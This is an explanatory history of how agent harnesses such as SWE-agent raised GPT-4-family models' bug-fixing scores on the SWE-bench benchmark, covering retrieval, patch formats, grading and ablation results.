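# How new harnesses raised the bug-fixing scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2023 to 2026

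## Fixed models, changing harnesses and a benchmark of real bug reports

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Programmers soon wanted it to fix bugs in real software, but at first it almost never succeeded. Between October 2023 and late 2024, people outside the AI laboratories wrote a series of open programs that chose which code to send to GPT-4 and similar models, ran commands for them and tested what came back. The share of real bug reports that the models could fix rose several-fold, although the programs' writers never changed the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of one set of 300 reports with an early program of this sort and 28.3% with a later one.

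Such a program is called a harness, or a "scaffold" in many papers. It is everything around the model that supplies its context, tools, instructions and control flow (the order in which steps happen).

### What a harness adds

A model answers one request at a time, using the code in the request and what it learned in training. It cannot open a file or run a test, and nothing carries over to the next request unless somebody sends it again.

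OpenAI reproduces a bug report that illustrates the difficulty. It is a few lines long and comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. The function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because a variable named `kern` has no value when the code reads it. A competent programmer could guess the kind of fix from that alone (give the variable a value earlier), and presumably GPT-4 could too. But writing the fix requires seeing the function's code, and sympy has about 678,000 lines. This report names the right module, although others describe only a symptom.

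The whole repository is too large to send to the model. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a request in which 1,558 lines of material came to 20,882 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that rate, the average repository in the paper's collection, with 438,000 lines, would take nearly six million tokens. The version of GPT-4 tested in the paper accepts 32,768 tokens. Its successor of November 2023 accepts about 128,000, but the average repository would need more than 40 times that.

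The simplest harness deals with this by searching the repository for files that share words with the bug report. It pastes as many as will fit into one request and treats the model's reply as final. A more elaborate harness also gives the model a list of commands it can use (search for a name, open a file at a given line, replace some lines, run the tests). The model writes out a command, and the harness runs it and sends the output back with the next request. OpenAI trained its June 2023 models for this kind of exchange. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) describes models that reply with structured text naming a function and its arguments, so that a developer's code can then run the function.

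The harness repeats this exchange in a loop, so the model's fifth reply can depend on what the fourth command printed. The harness must also determine which code to submit. It may submit the code as it stands when the model stops, or it may collect ten candidate repairs and choose one by a rule, for example by counting how many existing tests each passes.

### Frozen models and dated snapshots

A benchmark score depends on the model, the harness, the problems and some luck. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same across the runs being compared. If two teams run a frozen model on the same problems with different harnesses, any difference in their scores comes from the harnesses or from luck.

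The maintainers of SWE-bench, the benchmark behind nearly all the figures in this history, keep one leaderboard that instead varies the model and runs each one in the same bare harness, a simple loop with only a command line. They still warn against comparing results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness. Version 1 extracted the model's command from ordinary text, while version 2 uses function calling. If such a small change can make comparisons between models unreliable, a new set of search and editing commands could plausibly affect scores much more.

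Outsiders can use GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets other programs send requests. To keep the model fixed, they have to name a snapshot, which is a single dated release. OpenAI promised in 2023 not to change a snapshot in ways that would affect its outputs. That promise doesn't cover a generic name such as "gpt-4", which points to the newest version, and OpenAI acknowledged that a newer version may do worse on some tasks. Five snapshots are relevant here.

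| Snapshot | Release | End of ordinary API access |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-32k-0613 (GPT-4) | June 13, 2023 | June 6, 2025 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | November 6, 2023 | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | January 25, 2024 | March 26, 2026 |
| claude-3-opus-20240229 (Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic) | March 4, 2024 | January 5, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 (GPT-4o) | May 13, 2024 | October 23, 2026 (scheduled) |

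The list is also far from a clean experiment, because OpenAI was changing the model while programmers were improving their harnesses. GPT-4 Turbo had a context window four times as long, and OpenAI advertised it as more capable and better at following precise instructions about format, which matters when the answer has to be a correctly formatted file. The January 2024 update complicates the comparison even more, because it could raise a bug-fixing score without any help from a harness. In *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), OpenAI wrote that the new snapshot completes code generation more thoroughly than the last one and was meant to reduce "laziness", the habit of leaving a task unfinished.

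OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) puts GPT-4o level with GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, which makes comparing scores across the two models look safer. But OpenAI was judging its own model on traditional benchmarks, which did not involve finding a fault in a large repository. Only comparisons within one snapshot isolate the effect of the harness. Comparisons across snapshots combine it with the effect of the model, and it is usually unclear how large each effect is.

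Rerunning the old harnesses on one common snapshot would settle much of this but is now hard to do. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but ordinary researchers mostly have to rely on results published at the time. The end dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

### How SWE-bench turns old pull requests into problems

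SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 problems from GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. A developer with a solution submits the proposed changes as a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. A merged pull request that resolves an issue therefore provides both a problem and an accepted solution.

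Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue (identified by a phrase like "fixes #24") and changed the project's test files. For each of these, they installed the project as it stood before the change, ran the new tests, applied the developer's solution and ran the tests again. They discarded cases where installation failed or no test went from failing to passing. They also discarded cases whose tests call a function or class that the solution introduced, because nobody could guess the name a developer would choose. About one in 41 of the original pull requests remained.

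Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 850 of the 2,294 remaining issues and sympy for another 386, while Flask has the fewest, at 11. A harness that suits Django's layout therefore has a large advantage.

For each problem, the input is the text of the issue and the complete code from just before the fix. The text averages 195 words and includes comments only if they predate the developer's first attempt at a solution, so that the discussion does not give away the answer. The tests stay hidden. What the model has to produce, with whatever help the harness gives, is a patch: a text file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. An invented example, for a function that fails on an empty list, looks like this:

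```
--- a/stats/mean.py
+++ b/stats/mean.py
@@ -10,3 +10,5 @@
 def mean(values):
+    if not values:
+        return 0.0
     total = sum(values)
     return total / len(values)
```

A plus sign marks a new line, and a minus sign marks a deleted one. The numbers between the @ signs show that three lines starting at line 10 become five. Such a block is called a hunk, and a patch may contain many. The unmarked lines are context, which must match the existing file. A model can identify the right fix and still produce a useless patch if it misquotes the context or miscounts the lines.

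The repositories average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The developers' own fixes, used as reference solutions, average 32.8 edited lines in 1.7 files, or about one line for every 13,000 in the repository. A few very large changes raise that average (the largest edits 5,888 lines), and the median fix alters around 15 lines in a single function. Much of the work is therefore fault localisation, which means finding the files, functions and lines that must change.

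### How the grader decides

The grader is the software that tests each candidate patch. It restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs the project, adds the hidden tests from the original pull request, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries once to repair it by trimming surplus context lines and recalculating the line counts. A patch that still does not apply scores zero.

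Two groups of tests then determine the result. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the reported problem is gone. For the sympy bug, the new test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the expected expression. Pass-to-pass tests, which programmers call regression tests, passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the rest of the program still works. The median problem has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

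A patch earns credit only if it passes every test in both groups. One that fixes the bug but breaks an old test gets no credit, and neither does one that passes only eight of nine fail-to-pass tests. The grader doesn't compare the patch with the developer's solution, so a very different fix can earn full credit.

In 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's makers rebuilt the grader around Docker containers, which are isolated, repeatable software environments, because a faulty installation could make a good patch fail. Comparisons between scores from before and after the change are therefore slightly less certain.

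### Three test sets

Running all 2,294 problems is slow and expensive, and many harness builders used a subset. Lite has 300 issues, and its makers chose them to be more self-contained. The SWE-bench website lists what they took out:

- issues with images, outside links or references to other issues, pull requests or commits
- issues with descriptions under 40 words
- fixes that touch more than one file, need more than three hunks, or create or delete files
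- problems whose tests check the wording of an error message

They then sampled 300 from what remained, across 11 of the 12 projects.

SWE-bench Verified came out on August 13, 2024. It has 500 issues that professional developers working for OpenAI judged to have clear descriptions and fair tests.

Scores on different sets are not directly comparable. OpenAI found that GPT-4o, in the same harness, resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. Comparing a spring 2024 result on the full set with an autumn result on Verified could therefore show a doubling even if neither the model nor the harness had improved. Lite also differs from the full set in difficulty. The developers who rated the problems expected about 22% of the full set to take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of Lite or Verified.

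Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not cover the same problems. In their main tests, Jimenez and colleagues could afford to run GPT-4 on only 574 issues, a random quarter of the full set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, bases the scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page on 484 of the 500 issues.

### Resolve rate and pass@k

The resolve rate is the percentage of issues for which the submitted patch passes all the hidden tests. On Lite, each issue counts for a third of a percentage point. If we treat the 300 issues as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 20% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 300}$, or about 2.3 points. At the same score, the standard error is 1.8 points on Verified and 0.8 on the full set. Testing two harnesses on the same issues removes some of this noise, but a lead of one point on Lite still means very little.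 Models also vary from run to run, and many published scores, including OpenAI's comparison of harnesses on GPT-4o, come from a single run.

Some papers instead report pass@k, the share of issues that at least one of $k$ attempts solves. If a model has probability $p$ of fixing an issue on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p = 0.2$ for every issue, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 67%. The gain from extra attempts depends on how the successes are spread across issues. A model that always fixes the same fifth of the issues and never fixes the others also has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@5 is still 20%.

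Under pass@k, a bug counts as fixed if any of the k attempted patches is correct, as though someone had used the hidden tests to pick it out. A harness that makes five attempts and submits one has to choose without those tests. Its resolve rate can therefore approach but never exceed the pass@5 of the same attempts, and the gap between the two is the share of bugs for which the harness produced a correct patch but submitted an incorrect one.

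## October 2023: one-shot patches from retrieved files

Jimenez and colleagues released the first SWE-bench harness with the benchmark as a baseline, and researchers usually call it the retrieval baseline. For each issue, it runs one keyword search and sends the model one request. The model gets no feedback on whether its patch worked.

### Ranking files by shared words

To choose the files, the harness ranks them with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. For an issue $Q$, each file $D$ gets the score

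$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\ln\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_{t,D}}{f_{t,D}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ in the issue. The logarithm measures how rare a word is, where $N$ is the number of files in the repository and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. For example, if `kernS`, the function with the sympy bug, were named in 4 of sympy's 1,666 files, its weight would be $\ln(1662.5/4.5)$, or about 5.9. A word that occurred in 800 files would have a weight of only 0.08.

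The fraction on the right grows with $f_{t,D}$, the number of times the word occurs in the file, but never reaches 1, so repeating one word can add only a limited amount to a file's score. The constant $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, sets how fast the fraction levels off. With $k_1 = 1.5$ and a file of average length, the fraction is 0.4 for one occurrence and 0.87 for ten.

The part in brackets corrects for file length, because a long file contains many words by chance. $|D|$ is the length of the file, $L$ is the average length, and $b$ (usually 0.5 to 0.8) sets the strength of the correction. With $b = 0.75$, a single occurrence in a file ten times longer than average gives only 0.08.

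BM25 ignores word order and meaning. It should do well when the issue names a function or includes the list of files and line numbers that Python prints after a crash. When a user only describes what went wrong on the screen, the faulty file may share few rare words with the issue. *SweRank*, a 2025 paper on finding the code behind a bug report, says that ordinary code-ranking models struggle with such reports because the reports are wordy and focus on the failure.

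The main alternative was dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and compares the lists. Jimenez and colleagues thought it unsuitable because issues and files are both very long and the query is in English while the documents are code. They made one small change to help BM25, putting each file's path at the top of its text so that a filename in the issue would count as a match.

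### One request and one reply

The request starts with a sentence of explanation, followed by the issue, the project's README and the retrieved files, with markers showing where each file begins and ends. A sample patch then rewrites two textbook routines, one that finds a greatest common divisor and one that draws a line on a grid. The request ends with an instruction to reply with a single patch in the same format. In the authors' tests, slightly longer and shorter instructions made little difference.

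Each model generated only one patch per issue, because generation was expensive. Decoding was greedy, meaning the model always chose the most likely next token, so repeated attempts would not have produced different patches. The code given to the model was limited to 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens, and each model's published score is its best at any limit that fitted its context window.

### The scores

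In an early version of the paper, GPT-4 (gpt-4-32k-0613, the June 2023 snapshot) resolved none of the 574 issues in a random quarter of the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 45 of 2,294 issues, or 1.96%. The SWE-bench website still gives that figure as the benchmark's starting point.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the same harness with two newer models. GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) resolved 1.31% of the full set and 2.67% of Lite (8 of 300 issues), at an average cost of $0.13 per issue. Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79% of the full set and 4.33% of Lite (13 issues), at $0.25. OpenAI's comparison of an early harness with a later one uses GPT-4 Turbo's Lite score, rounded to 2.7%, for the early harness, so any multiple calculated from it is based on only eight resolved issues.

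The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 probably scored zero because it was worse at this task than GPT-4 Turbo, not just because of bad luck. With GPT-4 Turbo's success rate of 1.31%, it would have had about one chance in 2,000 of failing on all 574 issues. Some of GPT-4's early progress on this benchmark therefore probably came from OpenAI's new snapshot, before anybody improved the harness.

Two other columns in the table below show what happened when the authors replaced BM25 with information from the real fix.

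| Model | Files chosen by BM25 | Files the real fix edited | Only the edited lines, with 15 either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.52% | 1.09% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0% (quarter sample) | 1.74% (quarter sample) | 3.40% |
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% | 5.93% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | – | – |

### Missing files and crowded requests

BM25 often failed to find the code that needed changing. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, it included every file from the developer's fix in about 40% of issues and none of them in 49%. At 13,000 tokens, where Claude 2 did best, BM25 included none of them in 65%. The model had hardly any chance on most of the issues where these files were all missing, although a patch can in principle fix a bug in a different file from the one the developer chose.

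Claude 2 resolved fewer issues when it was sent more code. Increasing the code from 13,000 tokens to 50,000 raised the share of requests that included all the right files from 26% to 46%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% (45 issues) to 1.22% (28 issues). At 27,000 tokens it scored 1.87%, too small a change to be meaningful. The longer requests should have contained nearly everything in the shorter ones, so the extra files seem to have hurt performance. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2's success rate dropped considerably as the total input grew, and concluded that models are easily distracted and bad at locating the faulty code in a long input.

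A short request usually lacked the right file, while a long one included it more often but made it harder to find among the others.

### Handing over the right files

To measure how much BM25 retrieval lowered scores, SWE-bench also tested the models with the files edited in the developer's fix instead, which it calls "oracle" retrieval. A harness can't fairly use this method, because the list of files comes from the answer. The files can also be incomplete as input, because a fix can depend on code in files it doesn't change.

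With perfect file retrieval, GPT-4 resolved 10 of the 574 issues, or 1.74%, and Claude 2 resolved 110 of 2,294. (The body of the paper gives 1.3% for GPT-4, but 10 of 574 is 1.74%.) Perfect retrieval more than doubled Claude 2's score, but it still failed to resolve over 95% of the issues.

In a second experiment, the edited files in the request were cut down to the lines the developer had changed, with 15 lines on either side. This showed almost exactly where the fix belonged. GPT-4 scored 3.40% and Claude 2 scored 5.93%.

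The counts of patches suggest that a good part of the doubling in GPT-4's score came from fitting the code into its context window and getting better-formed patches back, rather than from knowing the right lines. With whole files, GPT-4 produced a patch for only 472 of 574 issues, or 82%, presumably because the rest did not fit in the window. With collapsed files it produced one for 97%. The share of patches that could be applied rose from 32% to 41%, and the share of applied patches that resolved the issue rose from about 7% to 9%. These are relative improvements of 18%, 29% and 28%, which multiply to give the doubling.

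The overall rise is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The sizes of its three parts are only rough estimates, because ten successes are very few to divide up and the whole-file run, unlike the collapsed run, did not cover the full set.

### Patches that could not be applied

The largest single loss came from patches that could not be applied to the repository, so the grader never ran tests on them. With files retrieved by BM25, only 26.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches could be applied, compared with 14.8% for the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and 43.1% for Claude 2. The authors suspected that models had rarely seen patch files in training.

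When GPT-4 had the right files, 150 of its patches applied, but 103 of those applied only after the grader automatically repaired them. About a quarter of Claude 2's applied patches needed this repair.

Claude 2 seems to have outscored GPT-4 mainly because more of its patches could be applied. The paper gives two inconsistent counts of applied patches for the whole-file experiment (76 or 150 for GPT-4, and 1,078 or 1,455 for Claude 2). On the lower counts, 13% of GPT-4's applied patches resolved the issue, compared with 10% of Claude 2's. On the higher counts, the figures were 7% and 8%. Either way, GPT-4's applied patches were about as likely to be right as Claude 2's.

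A reliable way of editing files would probably have raised GPT-4's score by less than the several-fold gain that the application rates suggest, because the patches that applied were for easier issues. The developers' own patches for those issues averaged 34 lines, including context, compared with 50 for all the issues that GPT-4 attempted.

SWE-Llama is another reason for caution. Jimenez and colleagues made it by training CodeLlama, an open model, on issues and fixes from 37 other Python projects, so that it would write patches in the right format. Its larger version had the best application rate in their first set of BM25 results, at 53.6%, and resolved 0.70% of the issues. A model can learn to write tidy patches that don't fix anything. (SWE-Llama had trained only on requests containing the right files, and it tended to edit every file it received, which can't have helped when BM25 chose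 them.)

When Claude 2 was given the right files and asked to write out the whole file with its changes instead of a patch, its score fell from 4.8% to 2.2%. It also fell on the shorter half of the issues, from 7.8% to 3.9%, so long files were not the only problem. Neither format let the model change a few lines in an editor and leave the rest alone, as a programmer does.

### What happened to the patches that did apply

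For the 76 applied GPT-4 patches in the lower count, the authors recorded which tests each one passed. Ten resolved the issue. Another 30 did not change the test results, so the bug remained and nothing else broke. Three fixed part of the problem without breaking anything else. The other 33 each broke at least one test that had passed before, although three of these also made all the tests for the reported bug pass.

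One issue that Claude 2 resolved illustrates the kind of bug models could fix. Users of matplotlib, a plotting library, could set `sharey` to `True` or `False`, but `1` caused an error. The issue report contains the failing code and the crash output, which names the file and line. With that file in the request, Claude 2 extended two conditions to also accept 1 and 0. The developer rewrote the check more generally, but both versions pass the tests.

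Most issues required larger changes than GPT-4 made. Its patches that applied added or removed about six lines on average and rarely touched a second file, while the developers' patches changed an average of twelve lines.

### A limit of the models or of the harness

Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the best models of the time could resolve "only the simplest issues". Their experiments made it reasonable to think that the models couldn't do the work. Retrieval was the most obvious weakness in the harness, but scores stayed low when they removed that weakness. Even when they also showed the models which lines needed changing, Claude 2 failed on 94% of issues and GPT-4 on nearly 97%.

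But all of these experiments changed only what went into the request and still allowed a single reply, so they don't show whether a model is unable to fix a bug or just unable to fix it on the first try without checking anything. A human programmer would probably also do badly if they had to write a patch by hand, with correct line counts, and submit it without running it. The paper partly acknowledges this. It describes its approach as the simplest one available, encourages others to try agents, and suggests letting models run a fix against the existing tests before deciding whether to submit it.

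Their data show where a better harness could help. The formatting failures look easiest to fix, since a program can accept edits in a simpler form and generate the patch itself, with the right line counts. Retrieval could also improve, even without an agent. *SweRank* describes a ranking model, trained on real issues paired with the code developers changed, that beat earlier ranking models on Lite. A harness could also avoid the crowded requests by letting the model search for itself and open a small part of a file at a time.

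The 33 patches that broke a working test are a less certain case. Running the project's tests would have exposed many of them, provided the relevant tests were already in the repository. The 30 patches that had no effect would have needed a new test, written from the issue, to show that the bug was still there. In both cases the tests would have shown that the patch was wrong, but the model would still have had to produce a better one.

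A second attempt alone might have helped. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and the larger SWE-Llama resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama did. Together they resolved about 163, or 7% of the benchmark. This suggests that the two models weren't just resolving the same small group of easy bugs, though it doesn't show how much one model would gain from trying twice.

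Other errors had more to do with understanding the code. In one issue from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, a section of the output had the wrong format when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama received the right file and edited the right function, but its patch treated the setting as always on, even though a neighbouring function in the same file checked it first. The patch failed a test that turns the setting off. A harness that ran such a test could have sent the failure back to the model, but the model would still have had to notice the check in the neighbouring function and copy it.

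## Spring 2024: SWE-agent and commands designed for a language model

On March 12, 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a commercial "AI software engineer" that works in a loop with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. It was the first program to resolve more than a few percent of SWE-bench. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, reported that it resolved 13.86% of a random quarter of the benchmark, about seven times the 1.96% that Claude 2 had reached when given retrieved files.

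Nobody outside Cognition can tell how much of Devin's score came from its harness and how much from its model, because the announcement doesn't name the model and the company kept the program closed. Some of the gain could have come from a newer or specially trained model. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* mentions that parts of a version called Devin-Base had relied on GPT-4o, but OpenAI released GPT-4o two months after the March result. Devin's result therefore doesn't belong in a series of results for one frozen model.

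It did give open projects a score to compare themselves with. Shortly afterwards, Yang and Jimenez, who had helped make SWE-bench, released SWE-agent with their colleagues at Princeton. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI* reported that the first version resolved 12.29% of the full set. The version in the paper resolved 12.47%, or 286 issues, using GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview), the same snapshot that had resolved 1.31% with the retrieval baseline.

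*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024), a paper on another open harness, compared Devin and SWE-agent on the 570 issues that Devin had attempted. Devin resolved 79 and SWE-agent resolved 77, so an open harness around a model that anyone could pay to use did about as well as the closed product.

### A loop of thoughts, commands and results

SWE-agent begins by sending the model three texts. The first describes the available commands and the reply format. The second is an example of a successful session on an issue from a different set of problems. The third contains the issue itself and tips, such as reproducing the bug before trying to fix it.

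The model replies with a short comment on what to do next, which the paper calls a thought, and exactly one command. The harness runs the command on a copy of the repository inside a Docker container. It then sends back the output, called an observation, along with the name of the open file and the current folder. If a reply has the wrong format, the harness requests another, and it stops after three bad replies in a row. The loop also ends when the model issues the command `submit`, or when the requests for one issue have cost $4, in which case the harness submits whatever changes exist.

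The model edits files, and the harness generates the patch from those edits. This avoids the misquoted context and wrong line counts that had ruined nearly three-quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's patches with the retrieval baseline.

The paper includes one complete run on an issue from requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. A user had passed the request type as raw bytes, `b'GET'`, instead of text, and got a "404 Not Found" error. GPT-4 Turbo fixed the bug in ten commands. It searched for `sessions.py`, a file mentioned in the issue, and found two copies, one of them in a folder of build products. It opened the copy outside that folder, searched it for the function name in the issue, jumped to line 428 and inserted a check that converts bytes to text. Then it created a script, filled it with code that makes a request using `b'GET'`, ran it, got a success code, deleted the script and submitted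 the fix.

GPT-4 Turbo did not follow the tip to reproduce the bug first, so the run never showed that the script would have failed on the old code. The developer's fix used a conversion function already in the project. GPT-4 Turbo didn't find that function and wrote three new lines that do the same thing, and its fix passed the tests.

### The parts of the interface

Yang and colleagues use the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands and the format in which the model sees their results. They argue that existing tools suit people, who can skip text they don't need. A model has to process every line it receives, and irrelevant lines can make its answers worse. Their interface therefore has a few simple commands with short results. It is built on the Linux shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the model can still use ordinary shell commands.

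**Search.** The command `find_file` searches for a filename, `search_dir` searches for a string in a folder and `search_file` searches for a string in a single file. For a folder, the harness lists the files that contain the string and the number of matches in each, but not the matching lines. If a search has more than 50 results, the harness prints only a message to use a more specific term. This keeps a common word from filling the request with text, but the model has to use another turn to search again.

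**File viewer.** The command `open` shows 100 lines of a file, each with its line number. Above and below them, the harness prints the file's path, its total length and how many lines are out of view. The model can move with `goto`, `scroll_up` and `scroll_down`. (In the paper's list of the descriptions sent to the model, the two scroll commands have their directions swapped.)

The `edit` command takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text. The harness makes the change and shows the updated code around the change. The viewer prints line numbers, so the model can copy them instead of calculating them.

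After each edit, the harness runs flake8, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code without running it. The harness checks only for serious errors, such as broken syntax, bad indentation or undefined names. If an edit introduces one, the harness undoes the edit and sends the model the error, the edited code and the original code. When the authors left the edited code out of this message, models more often repeated the same faulty command.

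The check makes some legitimate changes harder. For example, to remove an argument from a function too long to fit in the viewer, the model has to delete every use of the argument before removing it from the signature. Otherwise the check finds an undefined name and rejects the edit.

Each request includes all the earlier thoughts and commands, but only the last five observations in full. The harness replaces each older observation with one line giving the number of lines omitted. This saves tokens and removes outdated copies of files that the model has since changed. Once the model has corrected its formatting errors, the harness also removes most of the badly formatted replies from the record. When a command succeeds without printing anything, the harness reports this, because models otherwise ran extra commands to find out what had happened.

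SWE-agent's developers made many of these choices after watching the model fail. They ran SWE-agent on issues from a separate development set, read the records and wrote tips for avoiding common mistakes. One tip says to use `goto 583` to reach line 583 instead of scrolling there. They tried combinations of settings on 37 development issues to choose the viewer's length, how to handle old observations and the amount of randomness in the model's replies. This tuning didn't use the test issues, so it shouldn't have inflated the test scores.

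### One edit in the shell and in SWE-agent

One of the paper's illustrations comes from sympy's code for Diophantine equations, whose solutions must be whole numbers. The file `diophantine.py` has 3,093 lines. Line 404 reads `elif (total_degree > 3):`, and the model's planned fix would add a second condition to it.

In SWE-agent, the viewer already shows line 404 and its neighbours, and the model makes the whole edit in one turn. It issues `edit 404:407`, writes a new version of line 404 that also requires all the powers in the equation to be the same, repeats the next two lines of code unchanged, and adds a marker to end the replacement text. The harness then swaps in the new lines, checks the syntax and prints the result.

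With only a shell, the model first has to print the code. The usual command for this, `cat`, would print all 3,093 lines of the file. The commands `head` and `tail` print only the beginning or the end. The command `sed` can print a range of lines from the middle, but the model has to work out a new range each time it moves to another part of the file.

The model then has two main ways to make the change. It can rewrite the whole file, and risk damaging any of the other 3,092 lines, or it can use `sed` to replace a piece of text. `sed` is practical for changing one line if the model gets the brackets and quotation marks right, but changing several lines can take several commands. It normally prints nothing, whether it changed the line or found no match, so the model needs another turn to check the result. If the edit broke the syntax, the model gets no warning until something runs the file.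 In the paper's side-by-side comparison on a second sympy issue, changing the file took several shell commands but only one `edit`.

### What the loop added and what the commands added

To measure the value of the special commands, the SWE-agent paper also tested GPT-4 Turbo on Lite in a loop that had only the Linux shell, with and without a worked example.

| Harness | Model | Full set | Lite | Average cost of a resolved Lite issue |
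|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Shell only, no worked example | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Shell only, worked example | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | 18.00% | $1.67 |
| Retrieval baseline | Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 4.33% | $0.25 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus | 10.46% | 13.00% | $2.18 |

The same GPT-4 Turbo snapshot resolved 8 Lite issues with the retrieval baseline, 33 with a shell and 54 with SWE-agent. More than half of the gain came from letting the model use standard Linux commands to look through files, run code and try again. SWE-agent's special commands added the other 21 issues.

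The paper gives two easily confused figures for the benefit of its interface, each with a different baseline. SWE-agent resolved 18.00% of issues. That is 10.7 percentage points more than the 7.33% that an agent with only a shell resolved without a worked example, and 64% more than the 11.00% it resolved with one.

The 64% figure is the fairer of the two comparisons because SWE-agent also had a worked example when it scored 18.00%. It scored 16.3% without one. The special commands therefore added 7 points when both agents had an example and 9 points when neither did.

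The example helped the shell-only agent resolve 11 more issues, but helped SWE-agent resolve only five more. The authors think examples mainly teach a model to write commands in the correct form, which could explain why SWE-agent, with its simpler commands, benefited less.

Claude 3 Opus improved much less than GPT-4 Turbo. With the retrieval baseline, it had resolved almost three times as many issues on the full set, but in SWE-agent it fell behind. The authors had developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, which probably explains part of this. GPT-4 Turbo also had more to gain from a harness that writes the patch itself, since so few of its own patches had applied. A claim that SWE-agent multiplies scores by nine or ten is true for GPT-4 Turbo on the full set, but for Claude 3 Opus the factor is below three. (The paper is also inconsistent about Claude's result on Lite. A score of 13.00%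 means 39 issues, but an appendix counts 35.)

An agent loop can help even when there is no repository to search. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo fixed 87.7% of the Python programs in HumanEvalFix, a set of short programs that each contain a bug. An earlier paper reported 47.0% for GPT-4, but it may have used an older snapshot, so some of the difference could be due to the model.

The costs in the table cover only resolved issues, which tend to cost less than unresolved ones. Zhang and Fan put SWE-agent's average cost across all Lite issues at $2.51 per issue, for about 245,000 tokens.

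### Removing one part at a time

The SWE-agent paper also reports ablations, experiments that ran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite again with one part of the interface changed at a time. The last column of the table shows how many more or fewer issues each version resolved than the standard version, which resolved 54.

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate | Difference in issues |
|---|---|---|
| No `edit` command | 10.3% | −23 |
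| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −18 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −16 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −11 |
| No syntax check | 15.0% | −9 |
| All old observations kept | 15.0% | −9 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −7 |
| No worked example | 16.3% | −5 |

Some of these differences could be luck. An appendix reports six runs of the standard version, which resolved between 52 and 56 issues each, averaging 17.94% with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Although the totals were close, the runs did not resolve the same issues. The paper's pass@2 figure of 23.89% implies that two runs had about 36 successes in common on average, and that each resolved about 18 issues the other didn't.

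If each of those 36 disagreements could have gone either way, the totals of two identical runs would differ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36} = 6$ issues, or two percentage points. The six runs happened to agree more closely than that. Assuming the six-issue standard deviation, the effects of the worked example and of having search commands at all could easily be noise, and the two losses of nine issues are only suggestive. The effects in the top three rows are very unlikely to be noise.

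Removing the `edit` command lowered the score the most. The agent still had the search commands and the viewer, but it scored slightly below the shell-only agent's 11.00%. The viewer and search commands seem to have helped GPT-4 Turbo little when it had no good way to edit the code it found. The parts also depend on one another, so the losses from removing each one can't be added up to explain the total gain. Line numbers in the viewer, for instance, are much more useful when the editing command accepts them.

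The one-at-a-time search copied a feature of the code editors Vim and VSCode. The agent saw one match with some surrounding code and could move forward with `next` or back with `prev`. A person would skim a few matches and stop, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 11 fewer issues with this tool than with no search commands, which is good evidence for the paper's view that an interface for people can be a bad one for a model.

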